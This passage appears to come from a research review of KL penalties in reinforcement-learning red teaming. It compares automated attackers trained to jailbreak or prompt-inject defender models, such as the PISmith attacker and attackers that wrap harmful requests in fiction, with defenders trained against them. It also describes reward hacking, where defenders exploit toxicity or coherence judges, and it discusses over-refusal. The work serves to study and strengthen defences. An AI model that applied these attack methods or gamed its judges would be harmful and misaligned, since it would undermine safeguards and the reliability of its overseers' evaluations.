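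A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves a model's original weights frozen and adds a small trainable correction to them:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here W is one of the model's weight matrices, and B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. In GPT-2, a typical 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 weights. An adapter of rank 32, which Hong and colleagues used in some experiments, has 49,152. The product BA starts at zero, so the attacker starts out identical to the reference model. Training can then change it in only a limited number of directions.

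Adapters might therefore keep the attacker near its starting point without a term in the objective, although they limit only the directions in which the weights can change and not how far they move. Doubling B doubles the correction, and nothing in the method stops B from growing. A simpler explanation for the *RedRFT* result may be the learning rate. *RedRFT* compared adapters with training the last two blocks of GPT-2, about 14 million weights, and a learning rate that suits adapters may be too high for that. Measuring the KL divergence each run reached would help separate these explanations.

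Zheng and colleagues found that removing only the KL term had almost no effect, but this is weak evidence about KL penalties in general. The term's weight was only 0.001, too low to deter even gibberish, and the same runs also used a gibberish classifier that penalized unreadable text by up to 1.

The drop is also hard to interpret because their main score multiplies each prompt's toxicity by its novelty and counts only prompts that pass the gibberish filter. A lower score could mean weaker attacks, more repetition or more gibberish.

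### Replacing the penalty when successes are rare

*PISmith* tested its entropy bonus on a harder problem. The attacker was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on 100 examples. The defender was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model that its developers had trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents. The table gives the success rate of a single attempt, averaged over 13 sets of tasks. (The full method's loss has no KL term, so the two partial versions presumably lack it too.)

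| Version | KL penalty | Entropy bonus | Extra weight on successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | Yes | No | No | 5% |
| No entropy bonus | No | No | Yes | 9% |
| No extra weight | No | Yes | No | 57% |
| Full method | No | Yes | Yes | 87% |

These numbers are weaker evidence for replacing the penalty than they first appear. Dropping the KL term and adding extra weight on successes together gained only 4 points, and the large gains came from adding the entropy bonus. *PISmith* argues that the pull towards the reference model stops the attacker from finding new attacks. Testing that would take a run with the KL penalty, the entropy bonus and the extra weight together, which the table doesn't include.

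Results on other defenders suggest that the main problem was too few successes, and that the attacker could learn under the KL penalty when it succeeded often enough. On InjecAgent, a test in which the attack arrives through an agent's tools, standard GRPO with the KL penalty succeeded 61% of the time against GPT-4.1-nano and 46% against GPT-4o-mini, but only 11% against GPT-5-nano and 6% against Meta-SecAlign-8B. *PISmith* reached at least 95% against all four.

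The success rates are also a rough clue to how much the attacker repeated itself. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, standard GRPO succeeded in one attempt 5% of the time and at least once in ten attempts 13% of the time. Ten independent attempts with a 5% chance each would succeed at least once 40% of the time. Either the attacker kept trying much the same thing, or a few tasks were easy and the rest nearly impossible, and the published averages fit both explanations.

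*PISmith* calls the problem entropy collapse, but it provides limited evidence about variety of strategy, because the attacker's training instructions already prescribed one general approach. The entropy bonus mostly had to help the attacker find better ways of carrying out that approach. More varied training data also helped. Training on 300 examples from three datasets, instead of 100 from one, raised the single-attempt success rate from 87% to 99%. Against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo, a harder test with longer tasks, broader data raised it from 24% to 52%.

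### Adding an entropy bonus when successes are common

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested *PISmith*'s bonus in a setting where attacks often succeed. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 attacker against GPT-4.1, using GRPO for 200 steps. Before training, this attacker already succeeded on 23% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. All versions kept the KL penalty at β = 0.1 and used adapters of rank 64.

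The experiment compared three attackers. The first had no protection against falling entropy. The second had an entropy bonus on the first five tokens of each prompt, on the reasoning that a prompt's opening determines its strategy. The third used OPEFO (on-policy entropy-flow optimization), which rescales each token's update to balance changes that raise entropy against changes that lower it. Each attacker wrote eight prompts for every test request.

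| Measure | No protection | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Final entropy per token (nats) | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Word overlap between prompts (Self-BLEU; lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Distance in meaning between prompts | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus lowered attack success by about ten points. It made the wording noticeably more varied but increased the distance in meaning much less. Bullwinkel and colleagues read samples and found that without the bonus, the attacker almost always wrapped the request in the same kind of fiction. With the bonus, it used a wider range of fictional and professional settings, but every prompt still hid the request inside a harmless-looking scenario. OPEFO kept entropy steady but did not change the attacker's strategy.

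Even with β = 0.1, the attacker varied its phrasing but kept its strategy, which matches the prediction at the start of this section. This is not a clean test, because Bullwinkel and colleagues never varied β, and their k3 estimator and GRPO's normalisation both change the effect of setting β to 0.1. Still, it shows that a KL penalty with an ordinary coefficient does not guarantee varied strategies.

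The maximum weight of the entropy bonus was hard to set. At 0.1 it kept entropy at a moderate level, but at 0.15 it overwhelmed the reward, entropy rose sharply and the prompts became incoherent. The KL penalty and a judge that scored every prompt for coherence did not prevent this.

The bonus helped *PISmith*'s attacker and hurt Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker, which makes sense given their starting points. An attacker that almost never succeeds needs to try more things, while one that already succeeds most of the time gives up some reliable attacks when it has to be more random. Bullwinkel and colleagues also kept the bonus at extra strength until the average reward reached 0.8, compared with 0.5 in *PISmith*, and their maximum weight was ten times as high.

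### Where the narrowing comes from

If neither a KL penalty nor higher token entropy keeps strategies varied, the cause probably lies in the reward. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) studied how strategies become less varied when the defender learns too. Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 attacker with GRPO, using a reward that depended only on success, and a Phi-4-mini defender with DPO. Tava then measured how widely the attacker's prompts for the same request spread, as a fraction of the spread before training.

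After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, the fraction was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in three runs, while attack success kept rising. Results after rounds 4 and 8 did not meet Tava's criterion for reduced diversity, so a short experiment could have missed the effect. The attacker lost variety even though it used adapters, a gradual warm-up and limits on the size of each update, which may have helped stability.

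*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) looked for the cause of the attacker's narrowing by comparing co-training, a frozen defender and a run with half the learning rate. After 12 iterations, the attacker kept 89% of its spread against a learning defender but only 50% against a frozen one. Updating the defender delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. The size of the updates made little difference.

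Prompts that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than prompts that resembled earlier failures. That advantage persisted after the defender changed. Each round of training therefore rewarded the attacker for moving slightly closer to what had worked before, and these small shifts accumulated over training.

A KL penalty can limit this kind of narrowing, depending on its strength. Suppose half of the reference model's prompts are of the favoured type, and these succeed 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the rest. At β = 0.1, the best policy writes them 73% to 82% of the time. If half of all attempts succeed, GRPO's normalisation makes the same β act like 0.05, and the share rises to between 88% and 95%. At β = 0.001, it is practically 100%. The penalty can therefore preserve some variety of strategy when strategies are almost equally good, but less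 when one is clearly better.

Rewarding variety directly is an alternative, but it can be risky with modern attackers. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B as an attacker, raising its success rate from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goals it had trained on and from 21% to 29% on other kinds. The successful attacks became slightly less varied on average. Adding a diversity reward sometimes improved both variety and success on unfamiliar goals, but it also made training less stable, and some runs collapsed into very poor attackers.

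Wallace and colleagues report a more encouraging result for GPT-Red, which trained against a population of defenders. Its attacks varied widely between attempts, even within the same training environment. They judged this by reading the attacks, which is a reasonable way to recognise different strategies but makes the result difficult to compare with those for other systems. They note that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

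### How much of the text is readable

There is less evidence on readability than on success or variety. Kwon et al. and Hardy et al. found that some attackers produce gibberish or strings of obscenities when nothing rewards natural text. Outside reinforcement learning, *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) used a guided search for attack prompts and found that removing the perplexity penalty raised the average perplexity from 78 to 949. These experiments support using some measure of fluency, but they do not show that it has to be a KL penalty.

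Hong and colleagues' attacks on Llama-2-7b-chat show that an attacker can satisfy a readability penalty without making sense. The attacker had a KL penalty with β = 0.001, a classifier that penalised gibberish, and rewards for novelty. It found 196 prompts whose replies the toxicity classifier flagged. Many of the published prompts are grammatical but senseless, and several ramble without reaching a question. Most of the replies politely explain that the question makes no sense. When one prompt asked how many dogs can be in a litter, the defender replied that dogs cannot be in a litter, and the toxicity classifier scored that reply 67%.

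These prompts are confusing questions that expose an error in the judge more than a danger in the defender. Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people to attack the same model, and none of their 100 prompts drew a reply that scored above 50%. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign of how strong automatic red teaming is, but it may also be because people rarely write the kind of muddled question that triggered the classifier.

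The gibberish classifier classified most of the text in the instruction-following experiments as not gibberish, whichever training method was used. But that classifier was part of the training objective, and an attacker learns to satisfy the measure it trains on, so a fair test of readability needs a different model or human readers. AdvGRPO needs the same kind of test, because GPT-4.1 scored coherence during its training.

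Some recent work reports perplexity together with attack success and variety. For example, *There are Levels to It* (2025) reports low perplexity for an attacker that learns to conduct whole conversations. But this result covers only one finished attacker, so it doesn't show how perplexity would change with a different penalty.

### An experiment that would settle more of this

No study found so far from 2025 or 2026 trains a modern attacker at several values of β and also reports perplexity or human judgements of readability at each value. *VERA* comes closest, reporting success rates at four values of its KL coefficient. Existing methods would allow a more complete experiment.

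The experiment would train one attacker of perhaps 8 to 14 billion parameters against a frozen, safety-trained defender, with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. The penalty should use the k1 estimator in the reward, so that training follows the gradient of the intended KL divergence. Half of the runs would use adapters and half would train all the weights, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. This would supply the combination missing from *RedRFT*. The main runs should have no gibberish classifier, coherence score or novelty reward, because any of these could hide the KL term's effect.

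Hong and colleagues' results differed between seeds, so five runs per setting would be a sensible minimum, for a total of 60 runs. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their attackers on a single machine with four A100 GPUs, so this would be expensive but affordable for a well-funded laboratory.

Each run should report the KL divergence it reached as well as its β. The other measurements would be:

- **Attack strength:** the success rate according to a judge that played no part in training, with people checking a sample of the replies.
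- **Readability:** perplexity under a model other than the reference, and ratings from people who see only the prompt and have to say what it asks for.
- **Wording:** the overlap between prompts, with exact duplicates left in.
- **Strategy:** the share of prompts that use each tactic, according to people or a classifier that they have checked.

The effective number of strategies is the exponential of the entropy of the tactics' shares, so ten equally common tactics give 10. The attacker in Liu and colleagues' experiment that used one tactic 86.3% of the time would score at most 2.4 out of a possible 35, however varied its wording.

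Further runs would repeat the best values of β with *PISmith*'s entropy bonus and extra weight on successes, to test whether the KL term hinders an attacker that already explores enough. Doing all runs against both an easy and a hard defender would test whether a penalty helps most when successes are rare.

If attack success as scored by the independent judge kept rising as β fell to zero, and readers still understood the prompts, the reference model would be a hindrance. If success rose only in the training judge's scores while the prompts became harder to understand, the extra reward would come from that judge's mistakes. If the number of strategies stayed low at every β that gave a strong attacker, red teams would need a source of variety other than the KL penalty.

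## The case for keeping the defender close to its instruction-tuned model

A red team can discard its attacker once it has the attacks, but people will go on to use the defender. The defender usually starts as an instruction-tuned model, which already follows requests, writes code and answers questions. A safety reward measures none of these skills. The main argument for a KL penalty on the defender is that keeping it close to the starting model should preserve these skills.

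The penalty should also make it harder for the defender to exploit its judge. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) show the problem on a very small scale in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. They trained the language model DistilGPT2 to complete a sentence about a man with at most two tokens, and rewarded completions that a toxicity classifier rated as harmless. Without a KL penalty, the model ended up exploiting a quirk in the classifier by writing "member member" and "contributor contributor". With a strong penalty, it wrote "college professor" and "world leader".

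Larger defenders can find similar loopholes. In AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues give the defender zero reward if it answers an English request with more than 30% non-Latin letters, since switching language is an easy way to evade the judge. Their defender also has a KL penalty, so they evidently did not trust it to prevent language switching.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

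Forgetting is the loss of old skills during new training. The best-known evidence linking it to KL comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with different settings. Some learned by reinforcement learning and others by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate given answers. The researchers then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including common sense, instruction following and programming. At equal skill on the new task, the reinforcement learning models had forgotten much less.

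To find out why, they turned to a task small enough to train to completion hundreds of times. A small network first learned to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognise types of clothing. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at clothing. Its forgetting depended on how far its answers about digits had moved from the starting network's, measured in KL, and hardly at all on the training method. A quadratic curve in KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for 34% to 58%. For the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71%. (The 96% that Lambert quotes is the figure for the small network.)

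A correlation like this could arise even if KL didn't cause forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the effect of KL directly. They worked out which digit labels would give perfect accuracy with the least KL, then trained a network on those labels. That network forgot even less than the networks trained by reinforcement learning.

These results support staying close to the starting model, but they support a KL penalty less strongly. The language models trained by reinforcement learning forgot little even without one. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to training on the model's own current outputs, which mostly reweights what the model already does. They prove that with a yes-or-no reward, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the policy closest in KL to the starting model among those that always succeed. For a defender, that policy would drop every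 harmful answer and keep the safe ones in their original relative proportions.

Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem does not establish that the penalty adds nothing in real training. It also implies that attackers trained with yes-or-no rewards keep the variety of their starting model, and many do not.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, agree that reinforcement learning forgets less, but find a looser link with KL. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, and tested them on the tasks they had not trained on, plus a mathematics test and two safety tests. The correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation. One Qwen model lost 14 points after imitation training moved it by only 3 nats. A Llama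 model moved 71 nats while learning arithmetic by reinforcement learning and lost nothing. (The comparison may be unfair if the answers differ in length.)

A model can forget safety along with other skills. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that when models were trained on school mathematics, their safety and helpfulness scores fell as their KL divergence from the starting model grew, although larger models lost less.

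Safety training may damage a model's other skills more than mathematics training does. After reinforcement learning, the AlpacaEval win rates of Chen and colleagues' 7- and 8-billion-parameter models changed by less than 2 points. Liu and colleagues' self-play defender lost 16 points on AlpacaEval 2 despite its KL penalty, possibly because its training required a larger change in behaviour. In a simulation that used bell curves in place of language models, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also starts to cause forgetting when the new target is far from anything the model already does.

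### How much harm the penalty leaves

The starting model has weaknesses as well as skills, and a KL penalty preserves both. To see how much harm this leaves, sort the defender's possible answers to one attack into safe and harmful, and suppose that every safe answer earns Δ more reward than every harmful one. Let p be the probability of a harmful answer. As with the attacker's odds of success, the best policy rescales the reference model's odds, this time downwards:

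$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p_{ref}}{1-p_{ref}}\; e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

Suppose an attack draws a harmful answer from the starting model 86.4% of the time, or odds of about 6.4 to 1. The judge gives 1 for a safe answer and −1 for a harmful one, so Δ is 2. The middle column below gives the share of harmful answers remaining at the optimum. The last column gives that share under the swapped divergence that k3 in the loss penalizes, using Tang and Munos's optimum.

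| β | Harmful answers, intended KL | Harmful answers, swapped KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.000001% | 4.3% |

The remaining harm under the intended penalty is serious at β = 1 and negligible at β = 0.1. Under the swapped penalty, it falls only roughly in proportion to β, because the defender is penalized when it stops giving the answers its reference model gives, including harmful ones. With AdvGRPO's defender settings (β = 0.05 and scores between 0 and 1), the swapped penalty leaves about 4% of answers to this attack harmful. The true figure should be lower, since GRPO's normalisation weakens the penalty as harmful answers become rare.

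These numbers are for one fixed attack, but a red team's attacker searches for more effective ones. Suppose it finds a prompt that the starting model answers harmfully 9,999 times in 10,000. With the intended penalty at β = 0.2, 31% of the defender's answers to that prompt are still harmful, compared with 0.03% for the fixed attack. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces the 31% to 0.002%.

The judge's accuracy matters just as much. If it scores a subtly harmful answer 0.8 and a safe one 1, the difference is only 0.2, and at β = 0.2 the original attack still gets a harmful answer 70% of the time. Lowering β would reduce that rate, but it would also make the defender more responsive to small score differences caused by the judge's mistakes.

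Suppose the judge slightly overrates refusals, so that refusing an ordinary request earns 0.1 more than answering it, and the starting model refuses 2% of such requests. At β = 0.1 the best policy refuses about 5%, and at β = 0.02 it refuses 75%. β has to be above 0.06 to keep these refusals under 10%, and below 0.23 to keep harmful answers to the original attack under 0.1%. A suitable β exists here because the judge's error is much smaller than the true difference between safe and harmful answers. This is probably the best argument for a small penalty on the defender, but it gets weaker as the judge gets worse.

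### A trade-off built into the objective

Zhao and colleagues state the problem in general terms: any non-zero KL penalty forces a trade-off between expected return and the probability of bad outputs. Return here means the reward minus the KL penalty. (They write the weight of the penalty as 1/β, so a large β in their paper means a weak penalty, and they use the same letter for a sampling temperature. The weights given below are the multipliers of the KL term.)

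One argument is that if the starting model sometimes produces bad outputs, the policy with the highest penalized return does too, because the KL penalty keeps the probability of those outputs above zero. Any policy that produces fewer bad outputs must therefore have a lower penalized return.

A defender can become safer without becoming less capable, but the KL penalty applies either way. In the example above with β = 1, a defender that never gives a harmful answer earns the full reward of 1, but it is 2.0 nats from its reference, so its return is −1.0. This is lower than the untrained model's return of −0.73. The best possible return is −0.37, from a defender that gives harmful answers 46% of the time. At β = 0.2 the trade-off still exists, but the defender with the best return gives harmful answers only 0.03% of the time, and eliminating them lowers the return by only 0.00006.

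In practice, harmful answers may instead survive because the model produces them too rarely to learn from them. In Zhao and colleagues' two-token experiment, where they could calculate the probability of a swear word exactly, standard training without a penalty reduced that probability quickly at first, then made little further progress because the model rarely produced swear words by then.

RePULSe trains a second language model to find low-reward outputs that the main model could still produce, and then directly lowers the probability of those outputs. The experiments used two chat models, with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, and a mixture of adversarial and ordinary prompts. RePULSe produced bad outputs less often than standard methods at a similar return. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack with GCG, a search for strings of tokens that trigger a harmful answer, though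 this test used only ten attack prompts.

Zhao and colleagues set the KL weight fairly high in these two tests, at 0.2 for the smaller model and 2 for the larger, so that training would come close to its optimum. For the larger model, an answer scoring −7 is barely bad and one scoring 5 is good. With that gap of 12 and a weight of 2, the optimum cuts the odds of the bad answer by a factor of only about 400. For the smaller model, a gap of 10 and a weight of 0.2 cut them by a factor of more than a billion billion. Any bad answers left in the smaller model therefore probably came from incomplete training, while some of those in the larger one may come from the penalty itself.

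### Penalizing only changes among good answers

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a penalty that avoids the trade-off. It concerns correct and incorrect answers to reasoning problems, but the mathematics is the same for safe and harmful ones. Let S be the probability that a policy's answer is safe, and let the superscripts + and − mark its distribution over safe and harmful answers separately. The swapped KL divergence then splits into three parts:

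$$D_{KL}(\pi_{ref}\|\pi) = D_{KL}(S_{ref}\|S_\pi) + S_{ref}\,D_{KL}(\pi_{ref}^+\|\pi^+) + (1-S_{ref})\,D_{KL}(\pi_{ref}^-\|\pi^-)$$

The first term penalizes changes in how often the defender answers safely, which is what safety training is meant to change. The last term penalizes changes in the mixture of unsafe answers. Only the middle term protects the mixture of good answers, so the proposed method, CoKL, keeps that term and drops the other two. The paper proves that the best policy under this penalty is always correct and keeps the reference model's proportions among correct answers. A KL penalty on the full distribution, in either direction, always leaves some incorrect answers if the reference is imperfect.

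CoKL depends on a reliable way to sort the answers. Mathematics has one, but if a safety judge mistook a harmful answer for a safe one, the penalty would preserve that answer. The method also needs examples of good answers from the reference model and discards any prompt for which it finds none, so it would discard the attacks on which the starting model always fails.

### Changes that the penalty doesn't measure

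The KL penalty is computed only on the prompts used in training, so a defender trained only on attacks can get worse at programming or start refusing requests for recipes without increasing the penalty. Such a defender would also lose the protection against overrated refusals in the example above.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* for models that learn a series of tasks involving images. They use Pinsker's inequality to prove that the loss on an old task stays small if the KL divergence from the old model to the new one, averaged over that task's prompts, is small. A small KL on the new task's prompts does not guarantee this unless the two sets of prompts are similar.

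Even when measured on the old task's prompts, the KL guarantees a loss of at most 5 points out of 100 only if it is below 0.005 nats per answer. A useful penalty will usually allow much more than that, so testing is still needed to find out whether the defender keeps its skills.

This limit seems to conflict with *RL's Razor*, which found that KL on the new task predicted forgetting on other tasks. The two are compatible if changes on one task usually spill over to others, because the same weights produce all the answers. Shenfeld and colleagues observed this pattern but say they can't explain how it works. A defender that learns to recognise attacks might change its responses to attacks a great deal and its other responses very little, or it might start to treat harmless prompts as attacks too.

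The simplest remedy is to include harmless requests in the training batches. Bullwinkel and colleagues mix them with attacks whenever they train the defender, and their KL term covers the answers to both. The penalty therefore increases if the defender starts treating harmless requests as attacks. It doesn't measure changes in how the defender writes long programs or mathematical proofs unless the harmless requests include such tasks.

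A designer could also apply the penalty to ordinary requests alone. The formula for residual harm would then no longer apply to attacks, because no penalty would keep the defender's answers to them close to the starting model's. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that replaying earlier training data greatly reduces forgetting, and that using a KL penalty to hold the model's predictions on that data fixed works better than ordinary training on it.

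Without a KL penalty on its answers to attacks, the defender could learn to exploit the judge, for example by answering every attack with the same odd phrase if the judge scored it highly. A reasonable compromise would be to use a small KL coefficient for attacks and a larger one for ordinary requests. The larger coefficient would add to residual harm only to the extent that the defender cannot distinguish disguised attacks from harmless prompts.

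Ordinary requests and attacks may call for different orders of the KL divergence. Luo and colleagues' guarantee uses the swapped order. In the small network of *RL's Razor*, the swapped order predicted forgetting slightly better than the usual one, explaining 96% of the variation rather than 93%. It therefore suits ordinary requests, where the old answers are worth keeping, but is a poor fit for attacks, as the table of harmful answers shows. AdvGRPO's k3 term applies the swapped order to both kinds of prompt.

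### Experiments that varied the penalty

Chen and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty preserves skills by running GRPO with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). The trade-off between learning and forgetting was about the same, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following. They conclude that the model forgets little because it trains on its own current outputs. With the penalty, their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models lost at most 3.4 points on other tasks, but they lost between 5.6 and 38.5 points after supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers.

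Luo and colleagues found more forgetting to prevent. They trained models on five tasks in turn, from medical images to financial charts, and measured accuracy on each task right after training on it and again at the end. These are the averages for GRPO:

| Model size | KL penalty | Right after training | At the end | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | No | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| 4 billion | Yes | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
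| 2 billion | No | 55.9% | 44.3% | 11.6 |
| 2 billion | Yes | 48.8% | 42.3% | 6.5 |

The paper concludes that the penalty does not reliably reduce forgetting and interferes with learning. Its results are more favorable than that, since the penalty made the drop in accuracy about 40% smaller at both model sizes. But the 2-billion-parameter model also learned much less with the penalty, so it had less to forget and finished with lower accuracy than it did without one. The paper's own method, which penalizes changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, brought the larger model to a final accuracy of 67.3%.

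The KL penalty did worse in supervised fine-tuning. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on financial or scientific questions with KL weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Weak penalties left forgetting almost unchanged, and stronger ones could reduce learning without restoring the lost skills. Here too, the program measured KL only on the new task.

Of these experiments, Zhao and colleagues' two-token task is the closest to a sweep of KL weights on a defender, because it rewards avoiding harmful text. KL weights of 0.1 and 1 gave essentially the same results as no penalty, and a clear difference appeared only when they raised the weight to 10. The reward was a classifier's raw score, so a weight of 1 may be weak on that scale. Two-token completions are also too short to measure many other skills.

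None of these four experiments trained a defender against an attacker that was also learning. A sweep that does so should report KL separately for attacks and for ordinary requests. A defender has to move away from its starting model on attacks to become safer, and it would have to move by at least 2.0 nats on the 86.4% attack to stop answering it harmfully altogether. An average over both groups would not show whether KL rose because the defender became safer or because it lost skills.

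## The case for protecting the defender's abilities with data and rewards

The most direct way to preserve a defender's skills is to keep training it on them. A designer can put harmless requests in every batch, reward useful answers to them, and mix in examples of how the original model answered. On this view, a KL penalty is imprecise because it penalizes every change in the defender's answers, good or bad.

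A reward for answering harmless requests can deter over-refusal much more strongly than a KL penalty. Suppose the original model refuses 2% of harmless requests and training pushes the defender towards refusing all of them. If the defender words its refusals as the original model did, its KL divergence on those requests is log 50, or 3.9 nats. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.01 in Self-RedTeam, which makes the penalty about 0.04. If their reward gives +1 for answering a harmless request and −1 for refusing it, refusing lowers the reward by 2, about 50 times the penalty. At β = 0.1, the reduction would still be about five times the penalty.

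### What hidden reasoning did to Self-RedTeam

In Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites half of the seed prompts, and the other half go to the defender unchanged. The defender therefore sees plain and disguised requests, harmful and harmless, in equal shares. This mix was enough to keep it from refusing everything. After self-play, the 14-billion-parameter defender answered 95.5% of the disguised harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset of plain and disguised requests, down from 99.2%.

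Its answer quality, which the reward doesn't measure, declined much more. Each cell below gives the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, then the attack success rate on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts.

| Model | Original | Self-play with reasoning | With reasoning and supervised data | Self-play without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 21.1 / 86.6% | 14.3 / 51.0% | 21.2 / 53.9% | 19.1 / 31.6% |
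| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.4 / 86.4% | 20.7 / 31.8% | 34.9 / 48.9% | 31.7 / 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36.9 / 74.2% | 21.0 / 27.2% | 38.1 / 37.2% | 37.7 / 30.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7 / 67.5% | 17.7 / 14.0% | 21.4 / 21.4% | 23.3 / 2.4% |

At the same β, the models lost 7 to 16 points on AlpacaEval with hidden reasoning but at most 2 without it. A weak KL penalty therefore can't be the whole explanation. The learning attacker can't be either, because a 14-billion-parameter defender trained only on fixed attacks fell to 22.5.

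*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains separate attacker and defender models with GRPO and a KL term. It uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and rewards the defender for refusing only the harmful ones. When the defender also had to reason in a fixed format, its general ability fell, so *MAGIC* requires the format only of the attacker.

A larger β might have limited the damage in Self-RedTeam, which rewards the defender for using the format. If that reward is +1 for the right format and −1 otherwise, the defender can move up to 200 nats from its reference before the penalty at β = 0.01 cancels the gain. But the penalty compares the defender with the original model under the same instruction to reason first. If that instruction already makes the original model's answers worse, a strong penalty would keep them worse.

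Leaving out the reasoning also makes the defender answer fewer disguised harmless prompts, at least for Llama. The Llama defender answered 52.8% of them without reasoning, 85.2% with reasoning, and 93.6% with both reasoning and the supervised data.

### Supervised data as a KL penalty on other prompts

The supervised data consists of 30,000 answers from the original model, half to harmless WildJailbreak requests and half to prompts from HelpSteer3, a general-purpose dataset. The original model first answers each prompt normally, then, in a new session, writes reasoning that might have led to that answer. Each training example puts this reasoning before the answer, so the defender learns to reason first and still answer as the original model did without reasoning.

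This is nearly a KL penalty in its own right. Averaged over the original model's answers to an ordinary prompt x, the supervised loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{ref}}\left[\log \pi(y\mid x)\right] = D_{KL}(\pi_{ref}\,\|\,\pi) + H(\pi_{ref})$$

The original model's entropy doesn't change during training, so lowering this loss also lowers the KL divergence with the two models in swapped order. The match isn't exact in Self-RedTeam, because the model adds the reasoning afterwards and a filter removes up to 3% of the examples. The main difference from the penalty in the game is that this loss compares the models on ordinary requests, using answers that the original model gave in its usual format.

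Data and a KL term are therefore only partly alternatives. Self-RedTeam's recovery suggests that the choice of prompts for the KL comparison matters a great deal. It gives little evidence about whether a KL penalty on ordinary requests would have worked as well as the supervised examples.

The data also made most of the defenders easier to attack. Attack success rose by 10 percentage points for the 14-billion-parameter model and by 17 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The examples contain only harmless prompts, but training on them moves the defender towards the original model's answers, and this effect may carry over to attacks. For a Llama model whose refusals had been removed before training, however, the supervised data cut attack success from 53.6% to 24.0%.

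Recovery was also uneven across skills. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions such as length limits, the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 80.4% to 69.1%, and the supervised data raised its score only to 74.3%. The version without reasoning scored 79.9%. For the Qwen models, dropping the reasoning format looks like the better fix, because it preserved nearly as much on AlpacaEval and more on IFEval, and fewer attacks succeeded at every model size.

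### Rewarding good answers

AdvGRPO puts the quality of harmless answers into the reward itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues have GPT-4.1 mark each answer to a harmless request out of 10 for how well it meets the request, a, and how detailed it is, d:

$$H = \frac{a\,d}{100}$$

An answer with marks of 9 and 8 gets a reward of 0.72, a curt one with marks of 9 and 3 gets 0.27, and a refusal gets close to zero. Self-RedTeam would reward the first two equally. Because extra detail raises the score, the defender may learn to pad its answers.

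Half of each defender batch is harmless. The defender also has a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and trains through rank-64 adapters. Bullwinkel and colleagues keep the checkpoint from when the attacker's reward levels off, because further training risks overfitting the defender to a narrow set of attacks. This choice may also protect the defender's abilities.

When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 85.9% to 21.2%. The defender's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, fell slightly from 73.5% to 73.3%. Its compliance on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous (such as how to kill a Linux process), fell from 95.6% to 93.6%. Against a 7-billion-parameter attacker, attack success fell only to 31.7%, while the MMLU score was 73.4% and XSTest compliance stayed at 95.6%.

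The MMLU result is weak evidence that the AdvGRPO defenders can still write good answers, because MMLU only requires a model to pick one of four options. Self-RedTeam's 14-billion-parameter model scored 78.9% on MMLU both before and after training that lowered its AlpacaEval score by 16 points. IFBench, which like AlpacaEval tests instruction following, is more informative. The AdvGRPO defenders scored 31.3% and 29.7% on it, compared with 31.3% for the original model. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no AlpacaEval scores for the defenders.

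AdvGRPO gives the defender harmless requests directly, without having the attacker disguise them. This may be why compliance with WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts fell from 99.2% to 88.8% against the larger attacker, although XSTest compliance held up. Harmless data seems to protect compliance with the kinds of request it contains, and a defender that never sees harmless prompts disguised as jailbreaks can learn to refuse prompts because they are disguised.

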